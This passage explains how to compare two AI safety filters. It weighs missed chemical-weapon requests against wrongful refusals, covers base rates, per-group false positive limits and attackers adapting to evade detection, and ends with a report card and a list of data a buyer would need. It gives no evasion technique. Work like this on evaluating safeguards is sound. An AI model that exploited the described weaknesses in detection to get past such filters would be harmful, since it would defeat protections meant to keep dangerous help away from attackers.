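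Separate budgets for each category of harm partly address this problem. Suppose that one request in 100,000 seeks help with a chemical weapon. If filter A checks all traffic for such requests, it breaks even with filter B when missing one attack is as bad as about 35,000 wrongful refusals. Now suppose that a first stage sends filter A only the 1% of benign requests that concern chemistry, along with all of the attacks. About 0.1% of these requests are attacks, so the break-even point falls to 350 wrongful refusals per attack, and filter A wrongly blocks about 5,000 requests a day instead of 500,000.

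But all 5,000 would come from people asking about chemistry, who would have one request in 20 refused. The provider therefore also needs a limit on the false positive rate for any one group, and a way for professionals to get access. Setting that limit requires a judgement about fairness, which the cost formula doesn't include.

Attackers also respond to the filter, so the base rate π and the true positive rate T aren't fixed. If filter A drives attackers away and filter B attracts them, each filter needs its own base rate in the formula. Attackers may also learn to avoid detection. Suppose the base rate is 0.1% and they reduce filter A's true positive rate to 90% and filter B's to 50%. The break-even price then drops from 350 to about 120, which favours A. If they reduce the rates to 60% and 55% instead, it rises to about 980. A developer can't predict from tests on fixed prompts whether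 the break-even price will rise or fall, so attackers need time to adapt to both filters before the comparison.

A range of base rates reflects uncertainty better than a single number. If a provider considers a missed attack as bad as 100 wrongful refusals, filter A is the better choice only when attacks make up more than 0.35% of requests. If it considers a missed attack as bad as 1,000 wrongful refusals, the threshold is 0.035%. A provider with only a rough estimate of π may still be able to tell which side of the threshold it is on.

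### A report card for filters A and B

The first part of this card gives the rates measured in the original test on 1,000 attack prompts and 1,000 benign ones. The rest applies those rates to 10 million daily requests, assuming that between 0.01% and 0.1% of them are attacks.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack prompts blocked (95% interval) | 99% (98.2% to 99.5%) | 85% (82.6% to 87.2%) |
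| Benign prompts blocked (95% interval) | 5% (3.7% to 6.5%) | 0.1% (0.003% to 0.56%) |
| Attack prompts missed per day | 10 to 100 | 150 to 1,500 |
| Benign requests blocked per day | about 500,000 | about 10,000 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 0.2% to 1.9% | 7.8% to 46% |
| Values of M for which it costs least, π = 0.1% | 350 to 95,000 | 1.2 to 350 |
| Values of M for which it costs least, π = 0.01% | 3,500 to 950,000 | 12 to 3,500 |

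Chance errors in the test also make the break-even point uncertain. At a base rate of 0.1%, the 95% interval is roughly 250 to 480 if the errors in the four measured rates are independent. This uncertainty matters much less than the tenfold uncertainty about the base rate.

For a general assistant, the card favours filter B unless a missed attack is hundreds or thousands of times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Filter A makes more sense for a narrow stream of requests about a very dangerous subject. A buyer would still need several things that the invented test doesn't provide:

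- the true positive rate for each category of harm and each family of attacks, at the threshold the product will use
- the share of attackers who succeed when they know about the filter and can try again, with the time they had
- the share of attacks stopped that the model would otherwise have answered
- the false positive rate on recent real requests, and for the professions most likely to trigger the filter, with the number of prompts behind each figure
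- what a user gets after a block, how long any restriction lasts, and how to appeal
- the delay and running cost per request
- the date of the test and the version of the model and filter.

A regulator would also need the provider's assumed range for π and its value of M in each category of harm. With these and the error rates, an outsider can recalculate the choice and see whether it depends on the provider giving little weight to harm to other people.
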